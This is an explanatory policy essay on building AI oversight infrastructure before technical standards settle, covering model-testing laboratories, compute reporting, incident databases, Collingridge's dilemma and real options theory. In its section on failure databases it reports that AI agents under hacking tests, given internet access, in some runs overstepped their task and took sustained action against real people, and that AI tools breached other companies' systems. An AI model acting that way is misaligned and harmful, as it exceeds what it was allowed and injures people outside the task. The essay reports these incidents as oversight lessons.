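# Building oversight infrastructure for AI before technical standards stabilise

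## What has to be built, and why the timing is hard

Oversight infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the lasting facilities, staff, data systems and legal powers that let outsiders observe and test AI systems. Governments and independent bodies are building three main kinds: laboratories that test models, systems that record who holds and uses large amounts of computing power, and databases that collect reports of failures. All three depend on technical standards, which are agreed specifications or methods that let separate parties build compatible equipment or get comparable measurements. As of December 2026, none has a settled standard. A government that builds now may have to scrap some of the work when the methods change, but waiting may leave it without oversight when it needs it.

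### A laboratory that tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests leading AI systems before and after their developers release them, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. To measure an ability, such as breaking into a computer network, evaluators typically choose tasks that stand in for it, give the model instructions and sometimes tools, let it make several attempts, and grade the results, often with a second model. Developers can use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute also wrote Inspect, open-source software for running tests, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

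The institute has no legal right to the models. It relies on the goodwill of developers, most of them American, and in September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treated the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. But for those 17 days the institute, though well staffed, could not count on having the newest models to test.

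A settled test method would fix the tasks, instructions, tools, number of attempts and way of grading, all of which affect the result. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that evaluators can badly underestimate a model if they do a poor job of drawing out its best performance. (NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union.) Giving every model the same instructions makes a comparison look fair, but instructions that suit one model badly reveal little about what that model can do.

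The network's guidance is the nearest thing to an international test method, but its scope is narrow. It covers only existing tests that software grades automatically. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks), measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. A safety regulator would want results from most of these. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that best practice for testing whole AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, was not yet settled. The American standards agency NIST (2026) called the network's consensus preliminary.

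The United States has its own testing method but has not made it public. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials had finished the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but did not at first explain the metrics or how they would report results. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Other laboratories therefore cannot check their results against it.

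### A record of computing power

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI published estimates of who owns the world's leading AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, a common unit named after a widely used Nvidia processor. By its count, Google holds about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, and five American companies together hold over 70%. No company had to report its holdings to Epoch, so its researchers worked from analysts' estimates, company accounts, capital spending and their own study of large data centres. The resulting figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's in-house chips alone.

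An overseer would also want to know who uses computing power, not just who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, so a list of owners does not identify who is training what. Epoch's figures for China leave out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A government could require companies to report directly. The US Commerce Department proposed this in 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order had called for companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster of chips. The proposal set two cut-offs for reporting, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). For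 models, the cut-off was 10²⁶ computing operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. For clusters, the cut-off was 10²⁰ operations per second, and it applied only where the network between the chips ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster.

A settled standard would fix the unit and the cut-off for reporting, but American lawmakers and agencies are currently using several of each. The US Energy Information Administration wants an annual survey of every data centre of 1 megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A bill before Congress would set the cut-off at 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Another bill would require operators to disclose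 each facility's owner, energy use and water use, or face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards' *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (2026). The sponsors are concerned with electricity bills and the environment, and megawatts suit that purpose much better than they suit AI oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often detecting training this way would raise a false alarm.

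### A database of failures

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had, in a small number of runs, gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. Its staff had given the agents internet access for the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of the work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Shortly before the institute's report, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

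An incident database would collect these cases so that researchers could see how often such things happen and whether one precaution would have stopped several of them. To do that it needs a schema, the fixed set of fields and categories in which a database records each case. The institute's case shows how much depends on the schema. If the definition of an incident covers only products in public use, it excludes laboratory accidents. If it also covers tests, someone must decide whether several runs that went wrong in one evaluation count as one incident or several, and whether to list the company that made the model or the body that was running it. Two databases could therefore give different totals for the same summer's events. No single schema is generally accepted, and correcting one late can leave gaps in the record, because staff can add a new field but cannot fill it in for old cases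 if nobody wrote the facts down.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Scholars of technology regulation speak of a pacing problem, the tendency of innovation to outrun the laws and regulations meant to deal with it. AI testing is a fair example. The international network formed in November 2024 and completed its first best-practice document twenty months later, in July 2026. The next guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but within weeks of the July document, three organisations had already disclosed problems with agents. Agreed tests can also become saturated, which means that all the strong models score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

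Acting sooner may also fail, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right change, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have altered its design with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. By the time the harm was clear, the car had become entrenched, with so many other things depending on it that changing it required changing many of them too.

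The dilemma applies to the instruments of oversight as well as to AI itself. A testing laboratory that chooses its method in 2026 can't know what the models of 2028 will do. If it waits, the field may have settled on another method for reasons that have little to do with merit. The field has already begun to settle on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry standard, partly because new firms could then hire people who have trained on the same software. That would be a real saving, but it would also make Inspect harder to replace.

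Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo, and to keep several options open. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. Those are the forecasts Collingridge had declared impossible. Croy added that a less flexible course can be more reasonable when a problem is urgent.

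The objection is sound against a general rule that flexibility is always worthwhile, but it is weaker for AI oversight, where ignorance is far from complete. Evaluators already know that benchmarks saturate and that agents need different tests from chatbots, so they can predict which parts of a laboratory will become outdated first, even if they cannot predict what will replace them. This is consistent with Croy's own conclusion that most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

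### Rule, capacity and standard

Arguments about when to regulate AI often treat three decisions as one, though a government can make them at different times. One is to pass a substantive rule about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Another is to build the capacity to observe, which means a laboratory, its staff and the right to examine models. The third is to choose a technical standard, which in this example is the test and score used to decide whether a model can carry out such an attack. Reporting duties belong with capacity, even though they are laws that bind companies, because their purpose is to let the government observe. The same is true of a US bill that, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for refusing the National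 Security Agency access to a model and would set up a public registry of frontier models.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a strategy that depends on separating rules from capacity. Governments would avoid over-regulating in the short term while rapidly building institutions, information channels and legal authority. The paper assumes that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight will then be unavoidable, and that the necessary capacity takes years to build. The case for starting early depends on the last assumption, because an agency that could assemble a competent laboratory in a month would have little reason to do so in advance. The network took twenty months to produce one guidance document, which is consistent with that assumption, but a single case is weak evidence.

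Bullock (2026) claims that information-gathering powers and better hiring would increase security without significantly harming innovation, but this is a judgement unsupported by measurement. He concedes that a libertarian may expect the government to invent reasons to use its new powers. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns later misuse, which legislators can limit separately by restricting what an agency may do with the information it gathers.

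Capacity and standards are harder to separate, which causes most of the timing difficulty. A laboratory can hire staff and buy computers before anyone agrees on a test, but it cannot yet produce scores that another laboratory would accept. In the United States, auditors are similarly due to be hired before standards are ready. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the following January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

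Building before standards settle makes some sense, because standards come partly out of practice. NIST's contribution to the network's guidance drew on its testing centre's experience of measuring AI. If every government waited for a settled method before opening a laboratory, few people would have the experience to settle one. The risk is that whoever builds first also decides what counts as a good result. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, gives the director of the National Security Agency authority both to set the classified standard for "covered frontier models" and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch an error.

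### Build now, wait, or build in stages

A government that builds fully now adopts one test method, one unit and cut-off, or one schema, writes it into law and contracts, and pays for full-scale operation. Oversight starts early, but if the methods later change, some of the spending becomes a stranded investment, one that is no longer useful because the technology or the rules changed. This happened to American road agencies with DSRC, a vehicle radio standard that regulators later dropped in favour of an incompatible one. The other possibility is that the old method stays in use because too much depends on it, even when everyone knows of a better one. Economists call this lock-in, and Collingridge called it entrenchment.

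A government that waits avoids both, but it forgoes benefits and people suffer harms while nothing is built. Some of these losses are permanent, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once a developer has published them. Waiting also tends to leave things decided by default, and Collingridge called time itself a "powerful closer of options".

The remaining approach is to build in stages, starting with a small investment that provides some service now and makes later expansion cheaper or better informed. A laboratory might first hire its permanent staff and secure its computers, and expect to replace every test within a year or two. Genus and Stirling find support for this approach in Collingridge's work, since a system of many small units is easier to change than one made of a few large, specialised units. But small units can cost more for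 the same output. A first stage may also be too small to detect the failure that matters, or may never be followed by a second because nobody set a date for it. Whether staging is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

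## How real options theory weighs building now against waiting

Economists calculate option value by correcting an older rule, which tells an investor to go ahead with any project whose net present value is above zero. Net present value is the benefits the project's owner expects, in today's money, minus the cost. Because people prefer money sooner, economists discount future sums. At 10% a year, 110 next year counts as 100 now. The rule works when the investor must either invest now or never invest. It can be badly wrong when the investor cannot recover the cost, does not know how the project will turn out, and could decide later instead.

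Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows the error with a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs $800, and the firm cannot resell or repurpose it. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building today has a net present value of $300 and passes the test. The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would then have a 50% chance of paying $800 for sales worth $1,650, and would otherwise spend nothing. That plan has a net present value of $386, so the firm gains $86 by waiting, even though it gives up a year's sales.

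The net present value rule omits the cost of using up a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make, enlarge, change or abandon an investment later. A firm that builds today gives up this option, which was worth $386 here. Adding that to the factory's $800 cost brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory is worth. However, on Pindyck's figures the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88%, because the lost year of sales then matters more than protection against a low price.

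A laboratory for testing AI models would share some of these features. Pindyck counts hiring and training as partly irreversible spending, and notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. Software that suits only one test method may have no buyers.

### From wilderness to stock options

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. Leaving the land alone has extra value if people may later learn how much they value it wild, because they can still act on what they learn. This holds even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Environmental economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises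 only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, applied the mathematics of stock options to the decision of when to invest. A call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, or let the option lapse if the share does badly. An investor who can postpone a project has a similar choice. Their example of a public project was a canal through Everglades National Park. The government could build the canal later, but it could not restore the ecology after building it. The canal's benefits therefore have to exceed its costs, including the lost value of the park, by some margin. In the published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986) reported that under reasonable assumptions it is best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

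Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gathered this work into a 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. The environmental and financial versions had developed largely separately. Fisher, one of the originators of the environmental version, examined their relationship in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

### The investment threshold

In the basic model, an investor can at any time pay a cost I, and never get it back, for a project worth V. The value V changes all the time by random percentages. The investor knows what the project is worth today, but the further ahead one looks, the wider the range of possible values. The investor chooses a threshold, V*, and builds when V first reaches it. The best threshold is

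V*/I = β/(β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and σ (sigma) is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The cost of delay, δ (delta), is the yearly benefits the investor forgoes by not owning the finished project, as a share of V. These three values determine β (beta), which sets how heavily the investor must discount a payoff that will come only when V has risen.

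If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, roughly the yearly volatility of the stock market, then β is 2. Suppose the project costs 100 and is worth exactly 100 today, so building now gains nothing. A plan to build when the value reaches 150 would gain 50, but at an unknown date that may never come. In the model, the average discount factor for that delay is (100/150)^β, or 0.44, so the plan is worth 22 today. Waiting for 200 is worth 100 × 0.25, or 25, and waiting for 300 is worth 200 × 0.11, or 22. The best threshold is 200, which is the cost multiplied by β/(β − 1), or 2.

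If σ rises to 40%, the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. An investor who waits can profit if V rises and decline to build if it falls, so greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If σ stays at 20% but δ, the cost of delay, rises to 12%, the threshold drops to about 1.2 times the cost, which favours building. Pindyck notes that with no cost of delay the investor would never build, and that with an enormous one the ordinary net present value rule applies again. McDonald and Siegel found that the threshold also falls if the opportunity might suddenly become worthless. Their example was a firm whose new product a rival might make obsolete before launch.

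Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) reports that American manufacturing firms invested less when uncertainty was higher, as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory's trigger price with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity, and finds a good fit for both the timing and size of the investments. Both results concern private firms, and copper mining suits the theory unusually well because copper has a market price.

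### A worked example: one facility, two test methods

The formula describes a value that keeps changing. A contest between standards can be more like the widget factory, where one large uncertainty is resolved on a particular date. The example below is invented, and its units could be millions of pounds.

Suppose an agency wants to build a facility for testing AI models. Two test methods each have a 50% chance of becoming the standard, and the winner will be clear in a year. A full facility costs 100, and its designers have to commit to one method. In a year it will be worth 180 if it matches the winner and 80 if it does not. Converting a mismatched facility at that point would cost another 100 and add 100 in value, so the agency would gain nothing. The discount rate is 10%. H is the harm, in today's money, that the facility would have prevented during a year without oversight.

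A full facility built now will be worth 130 on average in a year. The present value is 118.2, and subtracting the cost of 100 leaves 18.2. This calculation leaves out H, on the assumption that even a facility with the wrong method prevents the first year's harm.

If the agency waits, it pays 100 next year for a facility that is certain to match and is worth 180. The gain of 80 is worth 72.7 today, and subtracting H for the year without oversight leaves 72.7 − H.

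The agency could also build in stages. It would spend 40 now on a small facility that prevents half of the first year's harm, then 65 next year to complete it for the winning method. The total of 105 is slightly more than the price of building all at once. The plan yields 64.5 − 0.5H.

Waiting is best if H is below about 16. Staging is best between about 16 and 93, and full building is best above that. Full building would have passed the net present value rule in every case, including those with H below about 55, where it is the worst of the three plans.

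Staging does well here because most of the early spending goes on components that stay useful whichever technical standard is adopted. The first-stage spending of 40 reduces the later bill from 100 to 65. If that later bill were higher, staging would be best over a narrower range of H, and at 86 the range would disappear. The first stage therefore has to save the agency at least 14 later on. An agency that spent its 40 on equipment for one method and then had to start again would have done better to wait or to build in full, depending on H.

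### When only building brings information

In the example, the winner becomes clear whether or not the agency builds anything. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption, that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, independently of the development itself. If information comes only from doing the work, an investor learns nothing by waiting.

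A drug company, for instance, has to run trials to find out whether a compound works. Pindyck gives a simple version with the widget factory. Suppose the firm must build this year or never, and the factory now costs $1,200, $100 more than the expected sales are worth. For $50, the firm can research the market and find out which way the price will go. It should do so, because half the time it will learn that the factory is worth $1,600 and build it, and otherwise it will drop the project. This plan is worth $150 on average, although building without the research fails the net present value test.

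This is a learning option, which Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman modelled in 1981 for research projects where each stage reduces the uncertainty about the finished product and the investor can stop at any point. Pindyck notes that oil companies used similar reasoning to argue that the government should help pay for synthetic-fuel demonstration plants, since only a working plant would reveal the cost of production. Pindyck later examined 1980s nuclear power stations as a case where an investment's cost can be more uncertain than its payoff.

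In national accounts, spending on equipment and buildings swings strongly with the business cycle, while spending on research and development moves only mildly. Learning options may also explain this difference. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, show that it could arise because uncertainty, which tends to rise in recessions, encourages firms to experiment but discourages them from buying machines. This explanation comes from a model, and others are possible.

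Suppose the agency in the invented example can discover the better method only by running a small facility of its own. If it waits, it still won't know which method is better next year, so the value of waiting falls from 72.7 − H to 27.3 − H. Staging is still worth 64.5 − 0.5H, so it beats waiting even if a year without oversight does no harm.

Real AI testing probably lies between the two cases. A government can read other laboratories' published results for free, and new international guidance will appear whether or not that government has a laboratory. Without running a laboratory, a government will find it harder to learn how long security clearances take or whether a developer will actually hand over an unreleased model.

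### "Pilot Early, Commit Late"

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, modelled a similar three-way choice for firms adopting AI. At the first of two dates, a firm can deploy an AI system in full, run a pilot, or wait. By the second date, AI has improved by an uncertain amount. A firm that deployed has already earned some profit, but because it built its system around older models, the system captures only part of the improvement, a share Tewari calls modularity. A firm that waited can now deploy if doing so looks profitable. A firm that ran a pilot has the same choice and has also learned to use AI well, which raises the profit from deploying.

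In the model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable but leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged, because a firm that has kept its options open can avoid the bad outcomes, while a firm that has deployed gets the average outcome. Piloting beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the cost of the pilot. If a firm learns mainly by running AI in daily production, that favours full deployment.

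Tewari's most surprising result is that faster progress can make committing to today's version of AI less attractive, even as it makes AI more valuable. In the numerical example, AI stands at a level of 1 today and the firm expects it to reach 1.8 at the second date. If a deployed system would capture 20% of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If it would capture 80%, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. If the expected level rises to 2.4, a pilot is worth 0.726, and deployment is the best choice only if the system would capture more than about 73% of the improvement, up from about 48%.

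Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the different outcomes and did not base them on data from real firms. The model also includes no cost for modularity, though a system with replaceable parts usually costs more to build. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the firm's holdings. The result is difficult to apply to public oversight, because a firm that waits loses its own profit, while the people harmed by missing oversight are mostly outside the agency that decides. The condition for a worthwhile pilot is easier to apply. A trial built around one temporary benchmark can meet its goals and still leave little of use when the models change.

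### Projects that take years to build

Economic models of construction time don't clearly support starting early when construction is slow, and in the best known of them, slow construction is a reason to wait. Winter and Bullock's case relies on the more intuitive view that it is a reason to start early.

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985; journal version 1987) models a project that requires $6 million, spent at no more than $1 million a year, and pays nothing until it is complete. The builder can stop at any time and resume later without penalty. With an interest rate of 2%, an opportunity cost of delay (δ) of 6% and volatility in the finished project's value (σ) of 20%, the builder should start only when the finished project would be worth about $11 million, almost double the $5.65 million present value of the spending. If construction were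 instant, $8.6 million would be enough. The threshold is higher for a slow project because the builder spends for six years before receiving any benefit, and the project's value may fall in the meantime.

Each payment in this model buys an option to make the next one, so the project value needed to justify continuing falls as the work proceeds. With $1 million left to spend, the builder should finish if the completed project would be worth about $1.8 million. A half-built project can be worth completing at a value that would not have justified starting it.

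In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied whether a construction lag changes the effect of uncertainty. In their model, the firm can abandon the project later if prices fall. According to the summary by Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck in *Investment Lags*, a lag can weaken the effect of uncertainty because the investor has more time to respond to an unexpected fall in price. But in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (2001), Sødal found an error that affected every numerical result in Bar-Ilan and Strange's paper, and argued that some of its conclusions needed to change.

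Later models support part of the claim. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electricity company that must meet uncertain demand and pays a penalty for both shortages and idle plant. When a power station takes one year to build, greater uncertainty delays investment, as in the standard theory. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible values it makes the company invest slightly earlier, in a smaller plant. A company that waits to see how demand develops may face eight years of shortage. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model so that it could be solved exactly. Uncertainty discouraged investment when the lag was short, but when the lag was long enough, moderate uncertainty encouraged investment and high uncertainty discouraged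 it. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that a longer lag normally raises the threshold for investing, but can lower it if the investor can recover enough of the cost or the project's value grows fast enough.

The electricity company is the closest of these to a public testing body, because both suffer when capacity falls short of need. Even so, the results support the fairly narrow conclusion that a long lead time can make uncertainty a weaker reason to wait, if shortages are costly and the builder can change course. A lead time is not in itself a reason to start early. If a facility takes three years to build, it opens in three years if the agency starts now and in four if the agency waits a year. Waiting a year still means one year without the facility, but that year comes later than it would if the facility could be built immediately. If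 AI systems are becoming more dangerous faster than the discount rate shrinks future harm, going without the facility in that later year will do more harm, even after discounting.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning can also favour acting early. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to control pollution in a lake. Acting keeps the choice open, because the regulator can lift the controls if it later learns that people care little about the lake. If it does nothing and the lake dies, it can't use what it learns later. The OECD notes more generally that a stream of benefits can be irreversible, as can the cost of an investment. For AI, the clearest case of irreversibility is the publication of a model's weights.

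The best plan for the hypothetical facility can depend on whether the harm is permanent. Suppose a year without oversight would certainly lead to a failure that costs 10 by the end of that year and nothing afterwards. H is then about 9, and the agency should wait. If the same failure cost 10 every year from then on, H would be 100, and the agency should build the full facility at once.

Irreversible harm is a reason to build now only if oversight would have prevented it. A laboratory that detects a dangerous ability but cannot stop or change the release may prevent very little harm, however severe. Money that an agency spends on the wrong facility cannot be recovered either, so the choice depends on which loss is larger and how likely each one is.

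### Deciding without market prices

The threshold formula works best for projects like a copper mine. To derive it, the analyst needs an asset, or a combination of assets, whose price moves exactly in step with the value of the project, a condition economists call spanning. For a copper mine, the spot and futures markets for copper provide that price, and the analyst can work out σ and δ from them. If no such asset exists, the analyst can still solve the problem by choosing a discount rate, but Pindyck points out that no theory then determines the correct rate.

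No traded asset tracks the value of AI oversight, and there is no price history from which to estimate how volatile a test method's value is. Standards also often change through a single decision by a regulator or a large company, whereas the basic formula assumes a steady run of small changes. Even for private projects, Majd and Pindyck warn that it may be difficult or impossible to estimate the project's value, σ and δ accurately. An agency that could not tell whether σ was 20% or 40% would not know whether benefits had to be twice the cost or nearly four times the cost.

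Simpler calculations, like the one for the invented facility, need no market price, but they need probabilities. Suppose H is 50 and the agency's advisers disagree. One thinks the two test methods have equal chances, so the staged build is best, at 39.5. The other is 90% sure that a particular method will win, which makes a full facility for that method worth 54.5, and so thinks the agency should start at once. Both have calculated correctly, and there may be no evidence that would resolve their disagreement before the year ends.

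Delaney's *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* models an investor who cannot assign reliable probabilities and dislikes that ignorance. Such ignorance usually lowers the investment threshold, but if there is a delay between investing and starting operations, a high enough level of ignorance raises it. So knowing that the probabilities are unknown is not enough to decide whether to build now or wait. In oversight, the probabilities may also depend on the decision, because a large national laboratory could help its chosen method become the standard.

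Public planners therefore tend to use methods that require less information. One is to calculate break-even values. The agency then only has to judge whether H, the cost of a year without oversight, is below 16, above 93, or in between. People who disagree widely about the risks of AI may still agree on that. Another method is to write several scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them, and see how each plan performs in each one. Planners can then compare regret, meaning how much worse a plan does than the best plan in the same scenario. The table applies this method to the invented facility and shows regret in brackets. It still treats the two test methods as equally likely.

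| Cost of a year without oversight (H) | Wait | Staged build | Full build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.7 (0) | 62.0 (5.7) | 18.2 (49.5) |
| 50 | 22.7 (16.8) | 39.5 (0) | 18.2 (21.4) |
| 150 | −77.3 (95.5) | −10.5 (28.6) | 18.2 (0) |

The largest regret is 95.5 for waiting, 49.5 for building in full and 28.6 for building in stages. A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret would therefore build in stages. Some planners also map out which step would follow which as conditions change, an approach called adaptive pathways.

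Comparing regret avoids the argument over probabilities, but the result then depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If the planners raise the worst-case loss from 150 to 250, the largest regret from staging rises to 78.6, and full building becomes the safer choice. The switch happens at a loss of about 192, so someone still has to decide whether a loss that large is plausible enough to include.

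## Does the theory favour waiting or building public capacity?

Writers on AI policy have applied the idea of option value without quantifying it, and have drawn opposite conclusions. Some argue that governments should hold off on new laws, while others want them to spend heavily, and soon, on the ability to regulate. Much of the disagreement is about what a government needs in place before it has the option to act later.

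### Holding authority in reserve

In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares a regulator to a firm that can postpone an investment. Rinehart argues that a regulator holds a real option because it can act now or wait until it knows more, and that a new rule uses up some of that option. The benefits of an AI statute must therefore outweigh both its ordinary costs and the lost flexibility. When technology develops faster than the law, Rinehart thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

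Rinehart (2025) aimed the argument at state legislatures in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, citing a tracking firm's count of 636 state AI bills in 2024 and reporting another 444 pending by early February 2025. One Texas bill would have covered AI developers, distributors and users of any size, and created a council that could issue binding rules on "ethical" AI. Rinehart preferred to rely on existing law. Consumer protection, product recall and anti-discrimination powers already apply to AI, and federal bodies have issued more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents.

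Rinehart admits that the regulator's option burdens companies, which cannot plan for a rule that may or may not come. This regulatory uncertainty helps to explain why large technology firms often ask for federal legislation. Rinehart answers that a badly designed state law could leave companies worse off than the uncertainty does.

*Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) submitted to the White House science office, offers a precedent for waiting. Under a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw every launch and landing but could not write safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. ICLE credits this arrangement with helping to create an industry that now has reusable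 rockets, and with giving the FAA enough flight data to write better rules. It does not compare these results with what would have happened under earlier regulation.

The precedent supports postponing rules when a capable agency is already in place, which is a narrower conclusion than "wait". When Congress postponed the rules, the FAA, which would write them, already had the power to license launches and investigate accidents, and a legal right to observe. Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to new models for 17 days in 2026, has no such right.

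### Building the means to act

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government without staff, information or suitable legal powers has few good options to preserve. They assume that building capacity takes years, that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will unavoidably be needed. By "transformative" they mean causing a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

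They do not defend the claim that such AI may arrive within ten years, and they concede that if AI progress levels off, most of what they recommend would be redundant. The spending would then be a stranded investment. When Bullock restated the argument in July, he allowed 15 years instead of ten and thought even a small chance of transformative AI was enough to make the case. They argue that oversight will be unavoidable by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which even a committed libertarian would not leave to the market.

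The recommended measures are mostly ways to gather information. Developers would publish some safety information and report more sensitive material privately to a federal agency, and auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law. Governments would test models, subsidise independent testers, share results with allies and set voluntary security standards for protecting model weights. They would also pay more for specialists and perhaps keep a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies. In the United States, Congress would establish the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in law and increase its funding.

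Some of the proposals concern the form of later rules. Agencies would define which models the rules cover, because a definition fixed in a statute soon goes out of date. Some duties would take effect only when a stated condition is met.

### Where the two arguments part

Rinehart assumes that waiting does little damage, because courts and agencies can already deal with the harms that AI causes. That is plausible for fraud or discrimination, which a court can punish and partly remedy afterwards, but much less plausible for dangers that no existing law covers. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They judge that a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and without breaking any law. Rinehart was writing more than a year before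 that model, but a theory of waiting has to allow for such developments.

The two sides also differ on what a regulator must do before it can act. Rinehart's regulator already has authority and can presumably use it when the evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock's government must first recruit experts, secure its laboratories and draft workable powers. The models of slow construction show that a long lead time does not by itself justify an early start. To justify one, Winter and Bullock must also assume that danger may grow quickly while the government is still building capacity, and they do believe that AI may improve exponentially.

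Another argument for building capacity does not depend on speed. An unprepared government that suddenly decides to regulate may do so harshly and badly, harming companies without protecting anyone. Capacity would then lead to a better decision as well as an earlier one. In the hypothetical example of the testing facility, it would raise the payoff from acting next year. This seems the stronger argument, because it holds even if danger grows slowly.

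An essay in Lawfare warned that regulatory mistakes are hard to reverse and become obstacles that outlast the technology they were meant for. Winter and Bullock say much the same, and cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. But Congress also rarely passes new laws. It enacted only 27 in 2023, so the option to legislate later is worth less because Congress may be unable to use it.

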